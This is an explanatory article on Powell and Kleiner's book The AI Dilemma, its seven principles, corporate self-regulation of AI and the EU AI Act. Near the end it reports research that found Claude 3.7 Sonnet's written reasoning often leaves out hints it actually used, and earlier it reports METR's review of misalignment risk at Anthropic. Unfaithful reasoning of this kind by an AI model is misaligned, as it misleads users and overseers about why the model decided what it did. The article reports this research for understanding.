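# Juliette Powell's seven principles for responsible technology in The AI Dilemma

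## Who is Juliette Powell, and what is The AI Dilemma?

*The AI Dilemma: 7 Principles for Responsible Technology* is a book by Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner about the risks of artificial intelligence and what companies, governments and the public should do about them. Berrett-Koehler published it in August 2023. Powell (1970–2025) was an American-Canadian consultant and broadcaster who taught at New York University. Kleiner writes about management. The book grew out of Powell's research at Columbia University into whether companies can regulate their own use of AI.

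### The two authors

Powell came to technology through television. She was born in New York and moved to Montreal at eight. In 1989 she became the first Black Canadian to win Miss Canada, and she also worked as a video jockey. According to a 2018 Columbia University profile, *General Studies Student Aims to Create a Repository for Data at Columbia*, her mother was studying to be a cryptographer and taught her to code at home. At 19 Powell founded a company that produced features with people such as Nelson Mandela and Steven Spielberg. By 2018 she was commenting on technology weekly on Bloomberg TV and Canada's Business News Network. Her first book, *33 Million People in the Room* (2009), was about using social networks to build a business.

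Powell co-founded the website We the Data with Intel Labs, the chipmaker's research arm, after working as a mentor for the TED conferences in 2011. The site was a campaign for people to control the data that others gather about them, and to benefit from it. Regalado and Leber, in *Intel Fuels a Rebellion Around Your Data*, reported for MIT Technology Review that Intel had paid for the site, which featured raised fists and stories comparing Facebook to Exxon Mobil. Powell was therefore working on data rights, the subject of the book's third principle, long before the book came out.

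Powell later founded Kleiner Powell International, a New York consultancy that advises organisations on AI and on responsible technology generally, with Kleiner as her partner. Her website lists Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations and the World Bank Group among her consulting clients. Both authors also taught at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, a graduate programme in digital media, where one of Powell's courses drew directly on the book. They were therefore selling advice on the problem they described, and Kleiner has been open about the advisory work that goes along with the book.

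From 2005 to January 2020, Kleiner edited *strategy+business*, a management magazine published by member firms of the accounting network PwC. Before that he oversaw computer coverage at the *Whole Earth Catalog* (NYU Tisch, *The AI Dilemma, 7 Principles for Responsible Technology Book Preview Event*, 2023) and edited the *Fifth Discipline Fieldbook* series, on how organisations learn. His own books include *Who Really Matters* and *The Age of Heretics*. This background shows in how he talks about AI. He says the same decision makers can be both the right and the wrong people to control it, which makes this a problem of organisational learning.

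### From thesis to book

Powell went back to school in 2017. She explained in CXOTalk's interview *Building Ethical AI* (2024) that people inside the industry are too caught up in what the technology can do to ask what it does to society. Columbia University's profile adds that she had stopped working to care for her mother, who had cancer, and was following the news when she read that a Google photo app had identified Black people as gorillas. She applied to Columbia to work on the responsible use of data, and her acceptance letter came on the day her mother died.

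"The Limits and Possibilities in the Self-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence", which Powell wrote at Columbia University, was a bachelor's thesis. Columbia described her as a final-year student at its School of General Studies who had not yet earned a bachelor's degree, and TechTarget, a technology publisher, calls the text an "undergraduate thesis". The trade magazine SupplyChainBrain reports that she wrote it while finishing a sociology degree. Powell and her co-author have both called it a dissertation, which in the United States usually means doctoral work. Its undergraduate status doesn't count against its argument, but readers who hear "dissertation" may assume a level of academic examination that the research did not go through.

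Kleiner told the rest of the story on the writer Jane McConnell's podcast, Imaginize World. Powell had been hearing from people in the industry whose employers asked them to do things they found unconscionable. She wrote about the problem at Columbia, asking whether companies could be trusted to regulate themselves, and Kleiner said her short answer was no. He was developing a book series at the time. He read her text and told her, "You have a book here", and it was the only title in the series that the publisher wanted. Powell then asked him to be her co-author. He said he knew only a little about the technology when he started.

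They began the book before generative AI, which produces text or images on request, reached a wide audience. They revised the book after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it came out in August 2023.

### Triple-A systems and the dilemma

Powell and Kleiner use the term "artificial intelligence" because the public does, but they prefer their own term, "Triple-A systems". Powell (2023) defined the three As in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a set of slides for a talk that autumn. A system is autonomous if it can perform tasks in complex environments without constant human guidance. It is adaptive if it improves by learning from experience, and algorithmic if software code manages what it does.

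The authors have not been consistent about this. Kirkus Reviews (2023) quotes the book's version as "algorithmic, autonomous, and automated", and the podcast Leadership Today gives the same three words. The version on the slides is the better definition, because "automated" adds little to "autonomous", whereas "adaptive" refers to the learning that separates AI from ordinary software. Powell relied on that distinction herself when she told CXOTalk that someone with a simple tax return needs at most a logic tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no steps, and no AI. A logic tree is algorithmic and automated but doesn't adapt.

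Under either wording, the authors count people as part of the system. They call Triple-A systems "sociotechnical", and Kleiner uses the term to include the company that made the algorithm and the engineers who worked on it. This is why so much of the book is about management.

Kleiner describes the dilemma in the title as a choice between two ways of regulating AI. Governments can act quickly and forcefully, or they can hold back and let companies find their own path. "Neither is fully acceptable," he told the Imaginize World podcast. He thinks AI is too useful to postpone, let alone eliminate, and too dangerous in the wrong hands to leave alone. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, however, The AI Dilemma describes the core of the dilemma as whether humans can learn to manage these systems. Near the end of the podcast, Kleiner also called the seven principles themselves "the seven dilemmas"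 and said the solutions were still being worked out. The list reads more like a set of problems to manage than a set of rules to comply with.

### The seven principles

The introduction opens with an experiment on self-driving cars, and the first chapter sorts the ways people judge AI into four "logics of power": those of engineers, corporations, governments and advocates of social justice. The principles follow. Four concern AI systems:

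1. Be intentional about risk to humans: weigh possible harm deliberately, even when doing so is costly or inconvenient.
2. Open the closed box: make it possible to find out how a system reaches its decisions.
3. Reclaim data rights for people: give individuals a say over the data about them.
4. Confront and question bias: look for the prejudices a system has picked up from its makers and its data.

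The other three concern the organisations that build the systems:

5. Hold stakeholders accountable: make companies and governments answer for the consequences.
6. Favor loosely coupled systems: keep the parts independent enough that one failure does not spread.
7. Embrace creative friction: let people with different priorities disagree, and accept slower decisions.

Powell told CXOTalk that around 2017, every other company was publishing its own principles for responsible technology. Much of this looked to her like greenwashing, because the principles came with no means of putting them into practice. She analysed what the codes had in common, and the seven principles are essentially the result.

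In autumn 2022, the Biden administration published its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to fall back on. In the first chapter of *The AI Dilemma*, which the publisher, Berrett-Koehler, has put online as *Four Logics of Power*, Powell and Kleiner write that these five "map onto principles that we had already identified in our research". They open five of their chapters with them.

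The titles alone show that Powell's principles and the White House's overlap on bias, data and explanation. It is less clear that this counts as independent confirmation. The AI Dilemma mentions in the same passage that other frameworks for responsible AI go back to 2018 or earlier, and Powell says she was distilling existing codes. The White House probably drew on the same ideas, in which case the two lists would have come out similar anyway. The overlap is decent evidence that the principles are mainstream, but little evidence that they work.

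### The Moral Machine

The experiment in the introduction is the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. It updates the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to steer a runaway tram away from several people and into one. The book's notes trace the puzzle to a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot. In the game, a self-driving car is about to crash and somebody will die whatever it does, so players click on the outcome they prefer. In one scenario, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

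Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) published the results in *Nature* as *The Moral Machine experiment*, using 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Players saw scenarios in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and the other twelve came from a pool of about 26 million, with two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives at stake. The software also randomly varied whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because all nine factors varied together, the researchers could estimate the weight of each one separately.

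They measured each preference as the difference between the probability of sparing characters with some attribute and the probability of sparing characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scenario. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. Since one group or the other had to die, players spared the younger group roughly three times in four. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

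Powell's slides report these three points of agreement accurately enough, except that they change "young over elderly" to "children over adults". She told CXOTalk that the experiment had drawn "233 million responses", nearly six times the real number. She seems to have confused the figure with the 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

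Her second slip affects the argument. She said that most people would rather save a younger life, but that in France and Italy "it was the opposite", because people there value the wisdom of the old. Awad and colleagues did not find this. They sorted 130 countries into three clusters by moral preference, and France falls in the Southern cluster, where the preference for sparing the young is *stronger* than elsewhere. KQED's *Should Self-Driving Cars Have Ethics*, a radio report on the study, mentions France in connection with this stronger preference. Italy is in the Western cluster, along with other European countries. The preference was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan and Indonesia, and the researchers linked this to collectivistic cultures that stress respect for older people. Perhaps Powell remembered that explanation and attached it to the wrong countries.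 Even in the Eastern cluster, the preference was not reversed. The paper charts it for 87 countries, with values from about 0.4 to 0.6.

Powell used the example to ask how anyone could program a moral compass into a machine when cultures disagree so deeply about what is moral. Awad and colleagues found differences between cultures, for instance on social status and gender. But they also wrote that broad regions of the world showed relative agreement, so the search for a shared machine ethics "is not doomed from the start".

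The study's players were self-selected, so they do not represent their countries, and the researchers warned policymakers against treating the data as the final word. A popular preference also does not settle what a car should do. A German government commission had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data. Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, told the radio reporter that such dilemmas are far from the most pressing question about these cars, and that the important problem is "just making them safe". The experiment still works as an opening for the book because it raises the question of who should decide. Awad and colleagues answer that neither engineers nor ethicists can settle it alone, and Powell and Kleiner devote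 their first chapter to much the same idea.

### Reception

The book has received almost no independent criticism. *Publishers Weekly*, the library journal *Choice* and the scholarly journals do not appear to have reviewed it. The one full review, from Kirkus Reviews, was glowing and said that for a single-volume introduction to these questions, "one could do no better". But Kirkus labels the review as part of its Indie programme, in which customers pay to have a book reviewed. *Kirkus Indie*, the page that sells the service, lists a standard review from $450, and authors with an ordinary publisher can order one too. The reviewers are professionals and Kirkus does not promise praise, but customers can keep a bad review private, so the published reviews lean favourable.

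Penguin Random House's sales page for the book quotes praise from Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, the media critic Douglas Rushkoff and the technology writer Om Malik, among others. Because the page is meant to sell the book, these endorsements show little more than who was willing to recommend it publicly.

Most of the attention came through interviews. The business school IMD picked the book for its book club, and Parra Moyano (2024) interviewed Kleiner for the club in *The AI Dilemma*. Powell was still giving interviews on related themes for a venture capital firm's 2025 journal. Interviews let authors explain their claims at length but are a poor way to check them. For example, when Powell told CXOTalk's audience about the 233 million responses and the French preference for the old, the host went straight on to the next question.

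## Why do Powell and Kleiner think companies cannot regulate AI alone?

Powell and Kleiner think self-regulation, meaning rules that companies set and enforce for themselves without legal compulsion, is both unavoidable and inadequate. Powell told CXOTalk in 2024 that the big technology companies "literally cannot" regulate themselves. Kleiner was less categorical on Imaginize World, where he said that the industry's track record "is not great" but that in some ways self-regulation has to happen anyway.

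### What Powell found

Powell tested a hypothesis on "all of the engineers that I knew", who worked for companies, non-profits and governments in many countries. She concluded that the main question was self-regulation, and then began comparing the companies' codes of principles. She became convinced that the problem was the pressure on a company as it grows. "The way you're funded will absolutely determine the way that you go," she said. A start-up that wants to expand takes investors' money and has to please them. It may then go public and have to please shareholders too, while staying ahead of its competitors. Each step brings compromises that the founders did not face at the start.

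She expected as much from companies with a duty to their shareholders, but not "shenanigans" from a non-profit like OpenAI. She was presumably referring to November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. The episode fits her argument, since the non-profit board existed to keep investors from having final control.

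Kleiner illustrates the pressure with a story about someone in the industry who was using software to scan social media. The software found predatory behaviour, content aimed at minors and hate speech. When she asked the client whether it wanted her to track this, the client said no, because it would then be legally liable, and asked for a system in which "we don't ever have to hear about it".

That reasoning is ugly, but it makes legal sense. United States law, for instance, requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but does not require them to search for it. A company that searches therefore takes on duties it could have avoided. If the story is accurate, the law is partly at fault, and new liability rules would do more good than a code of ethics.

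This is weak evidence for a claim as strong as Powell's. Kleiner was repeating what someone had told Powell about a company he did not name. Neither author has published how many engineers Powell questioned, how she chose them or what answers would have counted against her hypothesis. They were people she knew, and engineers who are unhappy with their employer have more reason to confide in a researcher than contented ones do. Interviews like these can show that a pressure exists and how engineers experience it, but not how common it is or whether some companies withstand it. To find that out, Powell would have had to follow a number of companies over several years, including any that kept their word, and compare their promises with their conduct.

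### The four logics of power

In the chapter that Berrett-Koehler put online, Powell and Kleiner explain why warnings from people like these engineers so often lead to no change. Each of the four logics makes sense on its own terms.

In the engineering logic, the first priority is the customer, meaning the company that buys or licenses the technology. The second is the technical challenge, ideally a problem that only a handful of people in the world can solve. The people the system will be used on come third, if the engineer thinks about them at all. The chapter's main source is Casey Cerretani, an AI systems engineer who has run teams of hundreds of developers at several large technology companies. "The task is to do the thing that the customer is asking for," he told Powell and Kleiner, and everything else may count as "noise". Responsibility for users falls to other departments, such as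 design, public relations and legal. Kleiner adds that software engineers have no equivalent of the Hippocratic oath and don't need the certification that makes other engineers answerable for a collapsed bridge. They release imperfect code and learn from how people use it, which works well until unintended consequences hurt somebody.

The corporate logic is to seek profit, growth and dominance over competitors for the benefit of shareholders. Cerretani described a "gung-ho race to get the technology in place". When a cloud business is growing by 70 percent a year, he said, "you don't go back and do a lot of housekeeping". Powell and Kleiner take "housekeeping" to mean any concern for the technology's effect on vulnerable people. That reads a lot into the word. Engineers normally use it for tidying up old code and data, and nothing else in the quotation is about harm. Cerretani was clearer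 elsewhere, when he said he could imagine "all the black hat ways" of using these systems and that there was "not much of an organizational conversation around that".

Bad news also gets lost before it reaches executives. According to the chapter, graphics specialists in many technical teams prepare the slides that executives see, and they may include only what they think the sponsors want to hear. Kleiner, who has worked with companies that had lofty ideals, thinks the desire for a good reputation is usually weaker than the desire of a company's core group to get richer.

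In the government logic, security and public service come first. Officials see AI as something to use, invest in and regulate. They have their own conflicts of interest. Politicians fear systems that manipulate public opinion, but can also use them against their opponents. A government that regulates AI may also be using it on its own citizens, and may be the last to notice when it overreaches.

The social justice logic puts people's rights ahead of efficiency, profit and security, and it serves people whom the other three logics tend to leave out. Powell and Kleiner quote the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who objects that the public has to prove that algorithms do harm and wants the burden of proof to fall on the companies that profit from them. Advocates push back through petitions, walkouts, leaks and the press, mostly after others have made the decisions.

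Powell and Kleiner call corporate logic "inherently narrow" but name nothing that the social justice logic leaves out, though it surely leaves out something. For example, if companies had to prove a system harmless before releasing it, they would also hold back systems that help people, including vulnerable people. Powell and Kleiner write that none of the four logics is "inherently right or wrong", but this claim would be more convincing if they had criticised all four.

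### Is any logic in control?

Powell and Kleiner write that "none of the four logics are in control," but their own evidence suggests that the corporate logic prevails inside companies. Several people in big technology firms told them that conversations about social justice and efficiency "never happen" there. They write that many companies become more secretive so that their leaders don't have to confront the clash of values, and that engineers who speak out discover how resistant the corporate logic is. Whenever the logics collide inside a firm in this chapter, the corporate one wins. Their statement may still be true of society as a whole, where a government can fine a company or ban its product.

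Cerretani worries about misuse but still works by the engineering logic, and he thinks regulating companies is the government's job. So the logics belong to roles more than to types of people. Winning over individual engineers therefore won't change much, because most of them will keep doing what their jobs reward them for.

A CXOTalk viewer told Powell that, whatever the code of ethics, business executives ultimately decide what is ethical and whether to enforce it. She agreed, and replied that anyone who wants to change such a decision has to understand the other side's perspective and what it can be persuaded to give up. She noted that Silicon Valley and the government collaborate a good deal, while corporations and social justice advocates seldom do because they are so often at odds.

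Powell applies this in her slides, where she asks executives about their reputation, about breaking regulations and about whether insurance would cover lawsuits. These questions turn harm to people into a cost to the company, so they should work wherever harming people is expensive. They would have failed with the client in Kleiner's story, for whom the expense came from knowing about the harm. On another slide, Powell asks, "What are you NOT willing to do to make money?" That question suits such a client better, but it appeals to conscience, and her research was about how conscience gets overridden.

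Esther Dyson, the technology investor and writer who wrote the book's foreword, objects that the four logics leave out time. She has a point, since a harm that takes ten years to appear may never trouble an executive who has to report profits every quarter. Dyson proposes using reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers against very large losses. A reinsurer may have to pay years later for a risk taken today, so it has a reason to charge careless companies more now. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, which are short for AI, and a harm that nobody can sue over costs them nothing. By 2024, Powell was telling executives to consider the short, medium and long term alongside the four logics.

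### The gene-editing precedent

Powell and Kleiner offer one example of people with different priorities setting limits on a technology together. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna developed CRISPR, a precise method of editing DNA, with Emmanuelle Charpentier. In a 2015 TED talk, Doudna described its medical benefits, raised the prospect of "designer babies" and called for a global conversation about the ethics. According to the chapter, 30 countries now ban or severely restrict research on changes to human DNA that children would inherit, and the World Health Organization keeps a registry of projects. Powell and Kleiner concede that no agreement has ever completely halted a technology.

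Powell overstated the precedent when she told CXOTalk that Doudna had said "we are not releasing it now". Doudna and Charpentier had published the method in 2012, and laboratories around the world were using it by the time of the talk. Doudna wanted to pause its clinical use in human embryos. That is much easier to agree on than a limit on AI, because altering an embryo takes a fertility clinic and few companies stood to make money from it. AI, by contrast, is "cheap, easy to use, and in many ways accessible", as Kleiner says. Even so, the call for a pause on embryo editing did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

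### Where catastrophic risk fits in

Powell compared Doudna's appeal with the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. "We didn't pause, we accelerated," Powell said, and she blamed "our capitalistic human DNA". She cited Italy as an exception because it had blocked ChatGPT, but Italy's data protection authority did so on privacy grounds and lifted the block after about a month.

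Powell took the danger seriously and said that an AI capable of destroying the world was "no longer science fiction". She also said that more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, had signed a promise at Bletchley Park in November 2023 not to deploy such systems, but the Bletchley Declaration contains no such promise. Its signatories recognised that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to work together on understanding the risks. Powell described an "arms race" in which both countries had set out to lead the world in AI by 2025. China's 2017 plan set 2030 as the date for world leadership, however, and President Trump's 2019 order on AI gave no date. The rivalry is still real, and it puts the same kind of pressure on governments that Powell had found in companies.

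Still, catastrophe takes up little of her work. Her slides list a dozen prominent signatories of the pause letter, then move on to productivity, biased systems and legal exposure. Her examples of unacceptable risk are predictive analytics that punish people, toys that lead children into dangerous behaviour and chatbots that pretend to be human. This is a little surprising, because her argument about competition applies more strongly to catastrophic risk. The leading lab stands to gain more, and a lab that holds back cannot stop a rival from going ahead. By September 2026, the year after Powell died, people inside the labs were making the same argument. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose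 restraint.

### Self-regulation in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good test of Powell's claim because it has promised more than most companies. In August 2026 it published a report on the risks of its own models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed parts of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that catastrophic harm was unlikely to come from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their makers did not intend. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher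 risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither.

Two weeks later METR published a closer look at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and this time the company used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

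Powell's claim that companies "literally cannot" regulate themselves was too strong, since Anthropic invited critics in and let them publish findings like these. But her underlying worry still holds, because Anthropic set the threshold, made the first judgement about whether its models had crossed it and decided how much of the evidence the public could read. METR could disagree in public but could not make the company act.

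Evidence from other companies gives Powell more support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the law prompted at least some of the work. The institute, which also advocates tighter rules, judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who decides. Openness has not steadily improved either. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the average company score on a transparency index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, though part of that fall probably reflects new questions and newly added companies.

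### Who writes the rules?

Powell had also told CXOTalk that technology companies testify before Congress and ask for regulation, and then say, "we're going to teach you how to regulate", because legislators don't understand the technology.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this description closely. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.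 He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy good practices so as not to lose staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in it. Powell left out this mechanism, which is real, but Amodei's evidence, like hers, is what one well-placed person has seen, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues,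 that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). There are grounds for suspicion. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing the race could help Anthropic stay ahead.

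But Sacks is an odd person to make the charge. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that he saw merit in a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry self-regulatory body, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. He thought this would be better than direct government regulation, but a body that the industry runs is at least as easy to capture as a government agency. The charge also doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary, since a company can be right that it needs regulating and still write the rules to suit itself. Kleiner said companies so often get the chance to do this because governments cannot pay experts as well as the industry does, so legislators end up depending on the companies for advice.

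## What do the four principles about AI systems require?

Powell presents the first four principles mainly as advice to executives. Each now has a counterpart in European law, so readers can compare what she and Kleiner asked for with what legislators have since tried to enforce.

### Be intentional about risk to humans

In a passage quoted by SupplyChainBrain, Powell and Kleiner write that being intentional about risk means working at the same time to realise a technology's potential and to reduce harm to people where a company deploys it. Kleiner contrasts this with fixing problems as they arise, such as driverless cars losing their Wi-Fi connection, getting in the way of emergency vehicles or driving into wet cement.

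In Powell's method, the "calculus of intentional risk", a company first assesses the risks and benefits of an AI system separately, then adds the result to the risk assessment for the whole organisation. She told CXOTalk that every company that had consulted her in the previous year kept these two assessments apart, in "two bubbles". For example, the engineers might know that a hiring tool misreads foreign CVs, while the people who insure the firm against lawsuits have never heard of the tool.

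Besides the questions about reputation, regulation and insurance, Powell asks in her slides what competitive advantage a company would lose by *not* using AI. That is a fair question, since caution has drawbacks too. But none of the questions mentions the people the system might harm, which is odd because the principle's title includes the word "humans". She addressed this better in the interview, where she said that the calculation changes once a product affects people, as in law enforcement. She advised companies to automate simple, repetitive tasks first, run small experiments away from the core business, and "not bet the bank" on AI.

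Her main example contrasts two chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when, as Powell tells it, most people had never heard of the organisation. It had little to lose, and it gained 100 million users in two months. Google had worked on similar technology for years, but it had billions of users who trusted it. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and "flubbed" the launch. An advertisement contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google then gave people access gradually, which Powell considers "much more responsible". She also credited Google with pulling back Bard's successor, Gemini, in early 2024, though Google suspended only Gemini's ability to make images of people, after it had produced historically inaccurate ones.

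Users, trust, investors and market position are all things the firm stands to lose. When the host remarked that these were self-serving business risks, Powell replied, "What would you expect?" But bad medical advice from a chatbot does no less harm to someone who acts on it because the chatbot's maker is obscure. Powell's own students were asking chatbots whom to date and what job to take, yet she left that risk to people out of the comparison. As she applies it, the calculus lets an unknown start-up take more risks with the public than Google can. That explains well why OpenAI moved first, but it is a poor example of being intentional about risk to humans. Google's caution may also have protected people, but only as a by-product of protecting its reputation.

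The calculus also depends on its inputs, and Powell got one of them badly wrong. She said that every prompt to a generative AI tool is "like dumping a gallon of water into the ground", and that this was a reason for a small shop to ask whether it needs such a tool. Data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, and power stations use more to supply them. But *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) puts the water used by the median Gemini text prompt at 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops. A US gallon is 3,785 millilitres, so Powell's figure is about 14,500 times higher.

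Google's figure leaves out the water that power stations use, and other estimates are much higher. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a page-long answer in 2025. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, estimated 10 to 50 millilitres for an answer from the older model GPT-3, including the water used to generate its electricity. Powell's figure of a gallon per prompt is still at least 75 times too high. By her figure, a shop that sends 100 prompts a day would use 100 gallons, somewhat more than an average American uses at home. It would use a little over one gallon by Mistral's figure and less than two tablespoons by Google's. Only Powell's figure would be a reason to give up the tool. An AI agent that calls a model thousands of times to finish one task would need its own estimate.

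### The EU AI Act

Fines can make a company consider harm to people even if its executives don't care about it. Powell and Kleiner described the EU AI Act before legislators had finished it, and some of what they told audiences is now out of date. In her slides, Powell expected the Act to become law in 2023. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed its most demanding duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, and the start dates below come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

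| Risk | Examples | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudification" apps | Ban | February 2025; December 2026 for nudification apps |
| High | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring, AI safety parts in regulated products | Risk controls and an assessment before sale | December 2027; August 2028 for regulated products |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure that AI is involved | August 2026; December 2026 for marking the output of some older systems |
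| Minimal | Spam filters | No specific duties | None |

Powell's slide has the same four tiers but lists "chatbots that pretend to be human" among the banned uses. The final law requires disclosure instead. Since 2 August 2026, users must be able to tell they are dealing with a chatbot, as the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* explains. Both authors give self-driving cars as an example of the high-risk tier. But the EU regulates vehicles mainly through separate approval rules, and most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them directly.

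Kleiner's mistake about audits matters more. He told Imaginize World that high-risk systems would need outside auditors, just as listed companies do, and he expected AI auditing to become "a major profession". According to the European Commission's *Article 43* summary, outside assessment is compulsory for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, only if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. Products already covered by other safety laws follow the procedures in those laws. Everything else on the high-risk list, including software for recruitment, education, policing and migration, goes through "internal control" with no third party, according to *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment*. Regulators can still inspect a provider's records and punish a false declaration. But EU law has providers assess themselves for most high-risk uses, which is closer to the self-regulation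 Powell distrusted than Kleiner suggested.

The fines are also smaller than Powell implied. She told executives to expect 6 or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, at least a percentage point more than under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and said that this plus damages "could literally wipe out a company". The top rate is 7 percent or €35 million, whichever is higher, but it applies only to banned practices. For most other breaches, the maximum is 3 percent or €15 million, according to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick. The GDPR allows up to 4 percent, so a company that breaks the high-risk rules faces a lower maximum rate than under the older law. A company with €1 billion in revenue and a 5 percent profit margin could lose €30 million, or 60 percent of its annual profit, but it would survive.

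In March 2024, Powell advised companies to start preparing "now, if not yesterday". The rules for the listed high-risk uses were originally due in August 2026 but have been postponed. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to governments that were slow to set up their supervisory systems. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published just one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave the EU more time, with changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay benefited companies that had ignored advice like Powell's to prepare early.

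### Open the closed box

Powell told CXOTalk that her second principle is "less about transparency and more about explainability". A company can publish all its code without giving the people affected any information they can use. For Powell, an explanation has to work for three audiences. Engineers need to know how the system behaves, regulators need enough information to judge whether the company has broken the law, and the people affected need enough to contest a decision.

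Powell gives the example of a person whom facial recognition mistakes for "a bad actor". The software is proprietary, so neither the accused nor a lawyer can examine it to prepare a defense, and a judge has little to base a ruling on.

She is right to prefer explainability here, because the police and the software company could give the accused useful answers without understanding the calculations inside the model. They could say which photograph the police searched with, how many other people the software suggested, how often it makes mistakes about people who look like the accused, and whether anything else connected the accused to the crime. The AI Act similarly lets people affected by many high-risk decisions ask the organisation responsible to explain the part AI played and the main elements of the decision.

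Large language models are harder to understand. Some people argue that they are too complex for humans to understand at all. Kleiner disagrees, and told SupplyChainBrain that the box is closed because the systems learn patterns from "unstructured masses of text and image" as they go along. But that is a large part of why they are hard to understand, since nobody wrote down rules that people could look up.

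Researchers can now recover some of those rules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The technique gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The reasoning that newer models write out before answering is not a reliable substitute for this tracing. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models hints about the right answer and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about 25 percent of the cases where it used them. A bank that asks a chatbot why it rejected a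 loan application may therefore get a plausible explanation that has little to do with the real cause.

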